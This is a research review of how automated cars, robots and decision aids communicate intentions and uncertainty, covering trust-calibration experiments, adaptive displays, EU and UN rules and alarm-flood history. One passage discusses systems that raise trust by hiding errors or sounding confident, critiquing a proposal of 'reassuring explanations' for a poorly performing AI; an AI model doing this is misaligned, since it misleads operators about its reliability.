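A single reading for the whole car also doesn't show which function is in trouble. Uncertainty may be low for the distance to the vehicle ahead but high for the lane markings. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested separate uncertainty information for different functions. This fits Lee and See's advice that trust should match each function, but it gives drivers more to read. In takeovers, less experienced drivers benefited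 most from the information. Interviews suggested that the added workload was a major obstacle to the benefits.

Showing uncertainty doesn't have to lower trust. In other simulator research, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain gave drivers more time to avoid a collision when the automation failed. Drivers also trusted the car with the symbol more. Their higher trust was partly deserved, because a car is safer to use when it warns of its own failures.

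### Trust after a failure

Drivers can also learn about a car's weaknesses before they set off. Researchers in Germany tested this by pausing a simulated automated drive after each manoeuvre and asking people how much they trusted the car. In their first experiment, with 31 people, a malfunction that ended in a safe stop lowered average trust from 5.7 to 5.1 out of 7, but trust returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre.

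In a follow-up with 47 people, some participants learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. They also practised a malfunction and the safe stop that followed. When a malfunction occurred during the main drive, average trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among people who had not received this information, but only from 5.8 to 5.7 among those who had. The information did not significantly lower trust before the drive.

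The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups had only 11 and 12 people. The researchers found a significant temporary drop in one group and no significant drop in the other, but did not test whether the two drops differed.

Trust can also be steady without being calibrated. A driver who knows that white trucks can confuse the sensors should trust the car less when one comes alongside and more once it has gone. Average ratings taken after each manoeuvre can't show whether drivers adjusted their trust in this way. The preparation may have taught people when to be careful or only made the malfunction less alarming.

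In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) had 30 participants drive a simulated Level 3 car with a small talking robot on board. For half of them, everything the robot said was accurate. For the rest, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong. The robot gave its reasons with each announcement or request on the first drive, and only when the driver asked on the second.

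People noticed the errors, rating the inaccurate robot 4.87 out of 7 for accuracy and the accurate one 5.73, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. The two groups obeyed the robot's requests to take over about equally often when it gave its reasons unprompted, but those with the inaccurate robot obeyed less often when it waited to be asked (p = .035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that automatic explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability.

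The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests in the whole experiment. The drive with reasons on request always came second, so drivers may have refused because they had already heard errors in the first drive.

The meaning of a refusal is also unclear here. A driver who ignores a request to take over distrusts the robot's message but still relies on the car to drive. The simulated car avoided a collision even when people refused, so relying on it did no harm. Calibrated trust in the robot and in the car would need separate measures.

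Takeover times give a clearer result. Drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over with the inaccurate robot and 1.54 seconds with the accurate one. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues think drivers spent that time checking the road for themselves. If so, an inaccurate message can slow a handover even when the driver responds to it sensibly.

### Wrong explanations for good driving

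A message can also lower trust when the machine has done nothing wrong except explain itself badly. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of simulated drives. The car always drove correctly, but each scene came with three different explanations, both spoken and written on the dashboard. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanations were:

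- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
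| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

People lost confidence in the driving even though it was identical. They lost about half a point more when the car announced a wrong action that would have caused a crash if carried out. But their trust in automated vehicles in general didn't fall over the session, so they seem to have judged only the car they were watching.

Whether they were right to lose confidence depends on the source of the error. If the explanation reports what the car's cameras and software have recognized, "cyclist" may mean that the car has misidentified a pedestrian and could predict the person's path wrongly next time. If a separate program writes the explanations, the same mistake may be unrelated to how the car drives.

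*Illustration: what a wrong explanation reveals.* Suppose that one car in ten has poor perception and misidentifies 30% of what it sees, while the other cars misidentify 2%. After one wrong explanation, the chance that the car has poor perception is:

*0.1 × p ÷ (0.1 × p + 0.9 × g)*

Here, *p* is the chance of a wrong explanation from a car with poor perception, and *g* is the chance of one from a car with good perception. If the explanation reports what the car has recognized, *p* is 0.30 and *g* is 0.02, so a wrong explanation raises the chance that the car has poor perception from 10% to 63%. If a separate program also garbles 20% of the explanations in every car, *p* is 0.44 and *g* is about 0.22, and a wrong explanation raises that chance only to 18%.

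A large loss of trust in the driving is therefore justified in the first case but not in the second, where people should mainly stop believing the explanations. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of car they are in. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation and the driving, so that people know the car can still drive when its explanation is wrong, but they warn that separate indicators could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

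The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would notice such errors, because participants saw each scene with all three explanations and had nothing else to do. A passenger looking at a phone might never notice that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian, and would then trust the car too much if its perception was poor. Participants also could only say that they would prefer to take control, because they had no controls to use.

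### When the car explains its own mistake

Distrust is easier to justify when the car's behaviour is wrong too. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) describes experiments on first-time passengers with both working and failing cars. In one experiment with 40 people and a working car, passengers who saw live explanations found the car's behaviour easier to understand and felt more in control than those who didn't (3.7 compared with 2.7), though neither group had any control.

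The last experiment introduced harmless failures. In all, 113 people watched a recorded ride online, and another 8 rode in a real car with a hidden human driver. The car made three mistakes:

- It waited ten seconds for a person who was standing beside a crossing.
- It stopped behind parked cars as if they were the end of a traffic jam.
- It stopped for a stop sign printed on an advertisement.

At the crossing and the advertisement, a short message reported what the car had supposedly detected. At the parked cars, the message mentioned only a delay. Some online participants could ask for more information. Those who did saw a picture with the object highlighted and, after some failures, a longer explanation. After each event, online participants said whether they would have liked to take over.

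Participants wanted to take over in 72% of the failures but only 22% of the normal events, so they could tell the two apart well. The extra explanation made almost no difference. In failures, people who could request it wanted to take over 71% of the time, compared with 73% for those who couldn't.

Schneider had expected the extra explanation to reduce the wish to take over, and treats the result as a limit to what explaining can achieve. For calibration, though, the result is reassuring, because the car was wrong and persuading people to leave it alone would have made their trust less accurate. At the parked cars, people who asked for more read "My sensors have detected the end of a traffic jam". Anyone who could see that the cars were parked could tell from this message that the system had mistaken them for a traffic jam.

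Schneider calls this an information dilemma, because messages that help passengers when the car works can expose its limits when it fails. Knowing those limits helps a driver who can steer round the parked cars, but it only gives passengers without controls more reason to be frustrated, unless they can call someone who can move the car.

The car also can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, but passengers may be able to help. In the online experiment, participants who could request more information did so in 46% of the failures and 26% of the normal events. Schneider suggests that a sudden increase in such requests could alert the operating company that a car is behaving strangely.

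## Who or what should decide when the machine speaks?

A passenger can decide when to receive an explanation by tapping a screen to request it. Designers can instead fix in advance which events the machine announces, or build a system that estimates what the person needs and adjusts its messages during use. All three involve a trade-off between the harm a message may prevent and the disruption it causes.

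### A rule for speaking

A message is worth sending when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of interrupting the operator:

*net value = (chance of a miss in silence − chance of a miss with the message) × cost of a miss − cost of the interruption*

Suppose that a missed response costs 100 points and an interruption costs 2. With these invented figures, the value of a message depends on whether the operator is already watching:

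| | Operator looking away | Operator already watching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss in silence | 5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of a miss with the message | 1% | 1% |
| Loss prevented | 4 | 0.5 |
| Cost of the interruption | 2 | 2 |
| Net value of speaking | 2 | −1.5 |

The machine can rarely detect with certainty where the operator's attention is. If the operator is equally likely to be watching or looking away, a machine that always speaks gains 0.25 points per event on average. A machine with a perfect sensor would speak only when the operator was looking away, and would gain 1 point. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the gain would be 0.65. If the sensor is right less than 57% of the time, always speaking gains more than relying on it.

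If a miss instead loses 1,000 points, the machine should speak every time, because the message prevents a loss of 5 points even when the operator is watching. If the machine stayed silent because it wrongly estimated that the operator was watching, it would lose 40 points to save 2, a net loss of 38. Designers therefore don't need to estimate the operator's attention for the most dangerous events, and a fixed rule is safer.

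This approach has a precedent in office software. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013, first published in 1999), Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel worked out when a computer should alert its user to a new email. People check their email eventually, so an alert is worth only what they gain by reading the message sooner. If a message loses 1 point of value for each minute it goes unread, and the user would otherwise open it in 20 minutes, an immediate alert prevents a loss of 20 points. Similarly, a cobot's announcement is worth little to a worker who would glance at the arm before it moves anyway.

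Horvitz and colleagues proposed estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from the user's calendar, office sounds and computer activity. Their version of the rule also covers alerts that combine several messages. The simple formula above treats each message separately, so it leaves out the cry-wolf effect. Someone also has to supply the numbers, and nobody knows how many irritating messages are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

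### Fixed rules against a robot that plans its speech

Designers can weigh these drawbacks once, before anyone uses the machine, and give it a list of events to announce. Hamid and colleagues did this for their selective car. Operators can learn such a list, and engineers can test every item on it. But a driver who has already seen a hazard gets the same message as one who hasn't.

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) compared a robot that followed hand-written rules about when to speak with one that weighed the benefits and drawbacks of speaking every 0.3 seconds. A person made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice for four meals, and the two could not use the same work station at once. The robot could announce where it was going, ask where the person was going, or tell them where to make the next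 sandwich.

The planning robot kept a probability for each place the person might be heading and updated it as they moved. It then simulated what might follow from each movement or message available to it, and chose the one with the best expected score for the team. The team lost points for every moment the job took and for collisions. For planning purposes, each message also had a cost, which was higher if the robot had just spoken:

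*cost of a message = 15^(1 − t ÷ 3)*

Here, *t* is the number of seconds since the last message. The penalty for a new message is 15 points immediately after the last one, about 3.9 points after 1.5 seconds, and 1 point from 3 seconds onward.

Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot:

| | Messages | Time to finish | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 95.4 seconds | −292.2 |
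| Hand-written rules | 4.4 | 98.7 seconds | −312.2 |
| Planned messages | 5.4 | 88.4 seconds | −236.4 |

The planning robot scored significantly better than the other two, although it spoke the most. This suggests that choosing useful messages mattered more than sending fewer. The differences in finishing time could have been due to chance (p = .11), and people's ratings of the three robots did not differ.

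The comparison was not quite fair to the hand-written rules. The planning robot chose its movements and messages together, whereas the robot with hand-written rules planned its movements as if it couldn't speak and then added messages. Some of the second robot's poor result may therefore come from how it moved. A fairer test would have both robots plan their movements the same way.

The planner also needed a lot of human guesswork. Unhelkar and colleagues modelled how people move around the kitchen using data from three people, and set other values by hand, such as a 90% chance that a person would answer a question. They found the costs harder to set as the number of possible messages grew. The robot also sometimes repeated itself needlessly.

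### A display that adapts to trust and workload

The kitchen robot's estimate of where someone was going could be checked when they arrived, but estimates of trust and workload are harder to check. Akash and colleagues tried to estimate both in the building-search task described earlier, in which people chose light or heavy armour with advice from a robot.

Their system treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high. It works as follows:

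1. The robot recommends armour on one of three displays. The sparse display shows only whether the robot detected gunmen and which armour it recommends. The medium display adds a bar for the level of danger, and the full display also includes seven thermal images.
2. The system records whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to decide.
3. It treats agreement as a sign of high trust and a slow response as a sign of high workload. It combines these signs with its previous estimate, the display it used, the type of recommendation and whether the robot's last recommendation was right.
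4. For the next building, it predicts how each display would change the person's trust and workload, and what that would cost in poor decisions and slow responses.
5. It shows the display with the best expected result, taking later buildings into account as well.

The designer decides how much correct decisions matter compared with speed by setting a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

*total score = w × decision score + (1 − w) × speed score*

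The decision score counts the seconds a person loses by searching in the wrong armour or meeting gunmen without protection. With equal weights, the system never used the full display, because reading it took too long. It mostly used the medium display, which was also best at bringing people out of high workload. When *w* was 0.91 or 0.95, the system used the full display for people who were very likely to have high trust, so that they would check the advice before following it.

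In this system, "high trust" means little more than that the person agreed with the robot's last recommendation. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust disagree 99.7% of the time. If the system starts by giving each level of trust a 50% probability and the person agrees once, the probability of high trust rises to 99.7%. The system therefore cannot distinguish someone who checks the images carefully and finds the robot correct from someone who agrees without looking.

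Response time has a similar problem. It averages about 0.7 seconds in the model's low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in its high-workload state, but a slow response could come from strain or from sensible checking. If the designer values speed highly, the system will discourage both strain and checking.

### What the trial showed

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to 196 people and tested the adaptive displays on two further groups of 100 and 97. People made the best decisions when they always had the full display, but they were faster with the sparse or medium one. The adaptive versions fell between the sparse and full displays on both measures. Raising *w* brought the results closer to those of the full display.

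This result shows that a designer can use the weight to trade accuracy against speed. It doesn't show that estimating the operator's trust and workload helped, because switching between displays at random would also produce intermediate accuracy and speed. Suppose people get 80% of decisions right with a sparse display, taking 2 seconds each, and 90% right with a full one, taking 4 seconds each. If each display appears half the time at random, they should average 85% in 3 seconds. An adaptive display has to beat that to justify the effort of estimation, and the trial had no random version to compare it with.

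### Letting the operator choose

Operators know things about their own state that no sensor can measure, so perhaps they should decide when the machine speaks. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments using the University of Western Australia's uncrewed-vehicle task. An automated aid recommended the right vehicle in 80% of missions. Students had either a sparse display, a full display that showed how the aid had worked out its advice, or a choice between the two for each mission.

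| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions in which they chose the full display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Students who always chose it | 5% | 14% |
| Ability to tell good advice from bad | No gain from choosing | No gain from choosing |
| Reported workload | Higher with a choice | No significant difference |

Choosing the full display took one click and caused no delay or clutter, but students used it in fewer than half of the missions. In the first experiment, they previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10 before choosing. They tended to choose the full display for missions that looked harder, which they rated 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others.

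Students did not clearly ask for the full display more often when the stakes were higher. In the first experiment, a wrong choice took more off a student's cash bonus in missions marked high risk than in those marked low risk. Students chose the full display in 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the expected-value rule, higher stakes should have made extra information more attractive. The bonus may have been too small to matter, though Tatasciore and colleagues think this unlikely because the same method had changed people's behaviour in earlier work.

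These experiments don't prove that choice is useless, because the full display did not significantly improve students' ability to tell good advice from bad in either one, so there was little benefit for choice to add to. But when Tatasciore and colleagues combined all six of their experiments with this task, the full display improved that ability and lowered workload on average. For a silent panel like this one, leaving the full display on seems a better default than waiting for people to ask for it.

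A driver or worker with less time may ask even less often. In *MRDrive* (2026), a pilot study of a mixed-reality driving simulator, two people could request explanations by touching a screen. They did so in the first three events but not in the last one, an emergency stop. Two people are too few to generalize from, but someone in a braking car probably wouldn't reach for a touchscreen. Letting the operator choose therefore works better for route updates and explanations after the event than for warnings.

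### Misreading the operator

A machine that senses people's state could offer explanations when they are too busy to ask. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* for emergency crews and others who have to work with an AI system at short notice. The system would estimate workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and use those estimates to infer the person's trust. It would then adjust the timing, length and form of its explanations, for example by giving a short summary to someone under a high workload.

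This design exists only on paper. To be useful, it would need accurate estimates for one person at one moment, and current methods haven't been shown to provide them. *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (Xiong, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a camera system that estimated workload as ten people assembled gearboxes with a robot. The system's estimates were related to measured heart activity in seven of the nine people with complete data.

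One sign the camera system detected was hesitation, which it registered when a person's hands stayed nearly still while working with the robot. But a worker may also keep still while waiting for the robot to hand over a part. Xiong and colleagues describe their output as a behavioural stand-in for workload, not a direct measure of it. That may be enough to find the step in a job that troubles most workers, but it's a weak basis for withholding a message from an individual worker.

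Researchers can check such estimates against what people report. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), 20 drivers rated their trust, perceived risk and workload whenever the automated car stopped at a stop sign or red light. These ratings give more detail than a single label of low or high, and researchers don't have to assume that anyone who goes along with the machine trusts it. But motorway driving has no regular stops for answering questions, and ratings are hardest to collect in the seconds just before an emergency.

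Wrongly classifying an operator as busy can do more harm than wrongly classifying them as free. The first mistake may lead the system to withhold a message they needed, while the second leads it to interrupt them. In the example at the start of this section, the first mistake loses 2 points and the second loses 1.5, but with a more serious hazard the first loses 38. A cautious designer would therefore let the estimate shorten or delay explanations but never suppress a warning.

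### When the display keeps changing

Even an accurate estimate can cause trouble if the display changes too often. An operator who learns where to look on one screen has to search again when the layout changes. Similarly, if a car announces pedestrians only when the driver seems distracted, a driver who hears nothing can't tell whether the car failed to detect a pedestrian or stayed silent because the driver seemed attentive.

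Akash and colleagues built their model from data on people who used one display throughout each mission, so it couldn't predict how switching between displays would affect people. They acknowledge that their display sometimes changed rapidly from one building to the next.

The choice experiments suggest that such changes may matter. In the first, missions with the sparse and full displays came in random order, and the full display lost its usual advantage in helping students tell good advice from bad. In the second, missions were grouped by display, and the results were closer to those of earlier studies. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that mixing the displays may have kept students from developing a consistent way of using the full one. But they also removed the six-second preview for the second experiment, so the mixing may not be the cause.

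*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tested software that took over tasks instead of sending messages. One version adapted to people's physiological signals, and another also kept adjusting its own method during use. On average, people rated the first version higher for trust (3.54 against 3.20) and lower for workload (2.38 against 2.99). The researchers suggest that the continual adjustment made the software less predictable. Adaptation may therefore be acceptable if people can learn the pattern behind it, such as "shorter sentences in heavy traffic".

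### Giving people what they want

A personalised display could follow each driver's wishes. In *Explainable Automation* (2020), Wintersberger and colleagues showed 56 people videos from inside an automated car. The participants rated their trust in the car in each situation and selected any objects that a display should highlight so they could trust the car and understand its actions. The less they trusted the car in a situation, the more feedback they wanted.

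This makes sense for passengers, since it reassures those who doubt the car without disturbing those who trust it. It could be dangerous for a driver who has to supervise the car, because one who trusts it too much would ask for little information and so have fewer chances to discover the mistake. The system in the building-search task, when set to favour correct decisions, did the opposite and gave the most information to people who seemed to trust the robot most. The interviews measured what people wanted from videos, so they can't show which approach makes driving safer.

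A system's goal matters as much as how well it reads people. If the goal is to raise trust, the system can succeed by hiding errors or sounding confident. Fernando and colleagues want trust to match what the AI can do, but their table of suggested responses includes "reassuring explanations to recover trust" when the AI is performing poorly. If the AI has made one harmless mistake, reassurance may be fair. If it keeps failing, trust should fall to match its performance, and the explanation should tell the operator what to check or when to take over.

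The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), on autonomous ships, proposes adapting explanations to operational risk as well as to the operator's state. Including risk is an improvement because the decision then accounts for the consequences of a missed response. This proposal, too, is untested. Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, address the conflict between the explanations people prefer and those that help them perform well by weighing preference against performance.

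In the building-search task, the system was designed for good decisions and fast responses, not high trust. It encouraged trust when following bad advice would waste only 4 seconds, and was more likely to encourage checking when the penalty was 20 seconds. It could do this because the designers knew that the robot was right 70% of the time and knew the exact penalty for each mistake. A car's reliability on an unfamiliar road in fog isn't known in this way. If the car overestimates how well it can see, it will encourage too much trust, even if it judges the driver's state accurately.

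## What do the rules require, and what has long use of alarms shown?

Most of the experiments so far lasted about an hour, but workers and drivers use the same machine for years, so this section looks at alarms and warnings that people have lived with for longer. It also covers European and United Nations rules, which limit manufacturers' choice of messages by requiring some machines to announce what they are about to do.

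### A duty to explain

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its ergonomics requirements (Annex III, section 1.1.6) cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must let its operators know, in a form they can understand, which actions it plans and the reasons for them.

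The wording probably leaves many cobots out of this duty to explain themselves. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", though elsewhere it links the term to machine learning. A cobot that drills the same holes from a fixed program is unlikely to count as self-evolving, even though its arm can startle a worker just as badly as the arm of one that learns.

The regulation also defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. Someone at the next bench who is within reach of the arm may count only as an "exposed person", and the duty to communicate planned actions doesn't mention exposed persons.

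The duty appears in a list of ways to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, so a manufacturer who met it with a stream of tiring announcements would work against the section's purpose. Another item is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and a well-timed signal can help with that.

Under a separate section (1.7.1.1), the information needed to control a machine must not be "excessive to the extent of overloading the operator". The regulation specifies neither a maximum number of messages nor a test for overload. The 2006 directive that it replaces contains almost the same sentence, so the limit predates the new duty to announce plans. It is also debatable whether "moving left next" counts as information needed to control the machine when the worker only has to stay out of its way.

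Messages can't replace physical protection. Manufacturers must first remove hazards or reduce them through the design, then add protective measures, and only then inform people about the remaining risks. The regulation's most specific timing rule is about starting a machine. If the operator can't check that the danger zones are empty, and the control system doesn't block a start while someone is inside, the machine must give a sound or light signal before starting. People must then have time to leave or prevent the start, but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds.

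The detailed requirements for machines that use AI may still change. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that an EU law in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation, which still applies from January 2027.

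Engineers often turn to voluntary standards for detail that a law leaves out. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes guidance on shared workspaces that ISO had previously published separately. The 2011 edition required robots designed for collaborative operation to show visibly when they were in that mode. This indicator conveys the robot's current state (SAT level 1), so a worker who sees it knows that the arm may move, but not when or where.

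### Notice before a car changes lanes

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover cars. For Level 2 systems, the closest equivalent is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply it use it to approve new vehicle types. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement.

UNECE gives the driver's over-reliance as one reason for the rules, noting that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better. A car must therefore report, among other things, whether the system is active, which manoeuvre is under way or planned, and when it is approaching a limit of what it can handle. In its original form, the regulation also set these times:

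| Situation | What the car must do | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| The car is about to start a manoeuvre by itself | Inform the driver visually | 3 seconds before, "where possible" |
| The driver's hands are off the wheel | Show a request to hold it | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| The hands stay off | Add sound or vibration | 10 seconds after the first request |
| The driver is looking away | Show a request to look at the road, normally with sound or vibration | After 5 seconds |
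| The driver keeps looking away | Strengthen the request | 3 seconds after the first request |
| The driver still looks away | Tell the driver to take control | 5 seconds after the stronger request |

The times for hands and eyes apply above 10 km/h. Only the first row concerns the car's intentions. The others describe warnings that require the driver to act, and the regulation specifies these far more exactly.

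At 130 km/h, a car covers about 108 metres in three seconds. The sentence "Changing lanes to pass a slow lorry" takes 2.8 seconds to say at 2.5 words a second. If it started three seconds before the car began to change lanes, the driver would hear the end of it just as the car began to move sideways. The original rule required only a visual message, which is quicker to take in but easier to miss.

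The original regulation left blank most of the specific requirements for manoeuvres that the car starts. *UN R171* (2024), an entry on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a proposal to add these requirements and to let some systems run without asking the driver to hold the wheel. The resulting amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

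The amended text replaces the three-second figure with a requirement that the car aim to give the driver enough notice to understand both the manoeuvre and the traffic. How much notice is enough depends on how complex the manoeuvre is and how many other road users are nearby. The notice can be shorter if a collision is imminent. The car must also announce a lane change through a second channel, such as sound, unless it has assessed that the driver saw the visual message. A flashing direction indicator doesn't count as informing the driver.

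This fits the evidence that the right lead time depends on what the person has to do. But it is harder to check than a three-second rule, because the authority that approves the car has to judge whether notice was "sufficient" instead of timing it. The second-channel rule also makes the adaptive messages described in the previous section part of the law. If the car wrongly concludes that the driver has seen the icon, it may change lanes without an audible warning.

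The regulation's section on messages does not limit how many a car may give. Messages must be unambiguous and timely, and when several are due at once, the most urgent takes priority, but a driver could still get all of them one after another. The manufacturer must list and explain every message to the approval authority, which could then notice if there are too many.

The amended text does require the car to count some warnings, but as a measure of the driver's inattention, not to protect an attentive driver from a car that announces too much. If the car has to escalate its requests for attention three times within 30 minutes, it must disable the assistance for at least half an hour.

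People who write these rules know about the risk. GlobalAutoRegs also hosts the reasoning for an amendment to an older UN steering regulation. The amendment concerned how a car should show that it has entered a road where it can change lanes. According to that reasoning, a "prominent" indication might distract or annoy the driver at a moment that demands full attention. Nobody seems to have applied this argument about one signal to all of a car's signals together.

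More announcements may follow as Level 2 cars do more by themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party in 2026 adopted a further draft extending hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car, and sent it on for a final decision. Norway's representative objected that such systems might come too close to automated driving.

### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

Process plants such as refineries do have numerical limits, but on alarms rather than messages about intentions. Much of the pressure for these limits came from an accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its investigation in 1997 as *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

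A thunderstorm that morning started a fire in one unit and disturbed others. A valve on the outlet of a vessel then stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel and eventually overfilled the system that carries waste gas to the flare. A corroded pipe in that system broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The resulting cloud exploded about five hours after the storm first disturbed the plant. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and repairs cost around £48 million.

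In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they split the alarms evenly, each operator had only 4.8 seconds per alarm. Dealing with an alarm can take minutes, because the operator has to read it, work out what it means, decide what to do and often adjust something.

The alarm priorities gave operators little help in deciding which alarms to respond to first. The control system had about 2,040 alarms, and 87% of them were high priority, including many that only provided information.

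HSE also blamed the displays, which gave operators no good overview of the process, so they couldn't easily see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. It also cited the operators' lack of training for a long upset and managers' failure to properly assess an earlier modification to the plant. Fewer alarms would have given the operators time to think, but the valve would still have been wrongly shown as open. For someone designing transparency messages, that wrong reading matters as much as the hundreds of alarms, because the operators needed to know the valve's true position.

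### Target rates

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. It gives benchmarks for the number of alarms that one operator receives:

| Average rate in normal operation | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
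| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

It has separate thresholds for the first ten minutes of a major upset. Up to 10 alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are definitely excessive. In the final minutes at Milford Haven, each operator's share was 125 alarms per ten minutes. The rate in the US Navy's Aegis exercise would have produced 52 in ten minutes.

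ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, uses similar figures. It treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage over a long period. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood, and a plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in one. The standard also suggests giving high priority to only about 5% of alarms.

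These targets come from engineering experience and surveys of plants. No experiment has shown that operators start to fail above ten alarms in ten minutes. Nine alarms that each need a phone call could be harder to handle than twenty that each need a glance. But a rough number is more practical than the EU's ban on "overloading" the operator, because a plant manager can check last month's alarm log against it.

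The targets also apply per operator, not per device. The Machinery Regulation mainly places duties on the manufacturer of each machine, who may not know what else is on the factory floor. A worker standing between four cobots that each give one message a minute gets four a minute, although each manufacturer may consider its own design restrained. The employer can better count the total.

### Warnings that drivers switch off

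Drivers can often turn off a car's warnings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has studied how many do by checking cars that owners brought to dealerships for service.

Reagan and McCartt (2016) did this with Hondas that had two kinds of warning, one for drivers about to hit the vehicle in front and one for drivers drifting out of their lane without signalling. Reagan and colleagues (2018) repeated the check with several other makes. Flannagan and colleagues (2016), at the University of Michigan, followed nearly 2,000 General Motors vehicles for about a year and recorded whether each warning was on while people drove.

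| | Collision warning on | Lane warning on |
|---|---|---|
| Hondas at dealerships | Nearly all cars | About a third of cars |
| Several makes at dealerships | 93% of cars | 51% of cars |
| General Motors vehicles over a year | 91% of the time | 50% of the time |

So drivers don't reject warnings in general. Collision warnings are rare, and the danger is usually easy to see when one sounds. A lane warning may sound many times on a trip, often because the driver has crossed a line on purpose without signalling. The warning is correct in the sense that the car did cross the line, but the driver already knows that. In that respect it is more like "Slowing for the junction" than a false alarm.

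These data can't show which feature of lane warnings bothers people most, since lane and collision warnings differ in frequency, urgency and usefulness. The General Motors study allows a cleaner comparison, because some of its vehicles beeped when the driver left the lane and others vibrated the seat. Drivers had the lane warning off 71% of the time with beeps and 38% with vibration.

The form of a warning can therefore matter as much as its reliability. The vibrating seat was on 62% of the time and the beep only 29%, so if both prevented the same share of lane departures while switched on, the seat would prevent about twice as many overall. But buyers were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of vehicle, so they may have differed in other ways. Some drivers may also have switched off the beep to avoid comments from passengers, who could hear it too.

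IIHS checks in the 2020s found lane systems switched on in close to nine out of ten cars. Many newer systems gently steer the car back into its lane instead of only sounding a warning, and they may give fewer unnecessary alerts. Owners have also had longer to get used to them. Whatever the reason for the increase, the earlier rates of 33% to 51% are no longer a good forecast for new cars, and they are not evidence of a fixed human dislike of lane warnings.

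A dealership check shows the setting on only one day. Some drivers may leave the warning on but no longer notice it, while others may have it off because they never learned how to turn it on. The year of General Motors data is better because it tracks the setting through ordinary use. But the setting shows only whether drivers tolerate a warning, not whether they respond to it.

Under UNECE rules, a Level 2 car must give a sound or vibration when the speed limit changes. The driver may silence this signal permanently, but the car must still display the limit at all times. Drivers can therefore avoid being interrupted at every village and still see the limit. Routine messages about intentions could work the same way, with an icon that stays on and a voice that the driver can turn off.

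### From alarms to intentions

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A signal that gives the operator nothing to do should go in a log or on a display instead. Most transparency messages don't meet this definition. For example, a worker whose hands are on the right doesn't need to respond when a system announces "Moving to the left panel."

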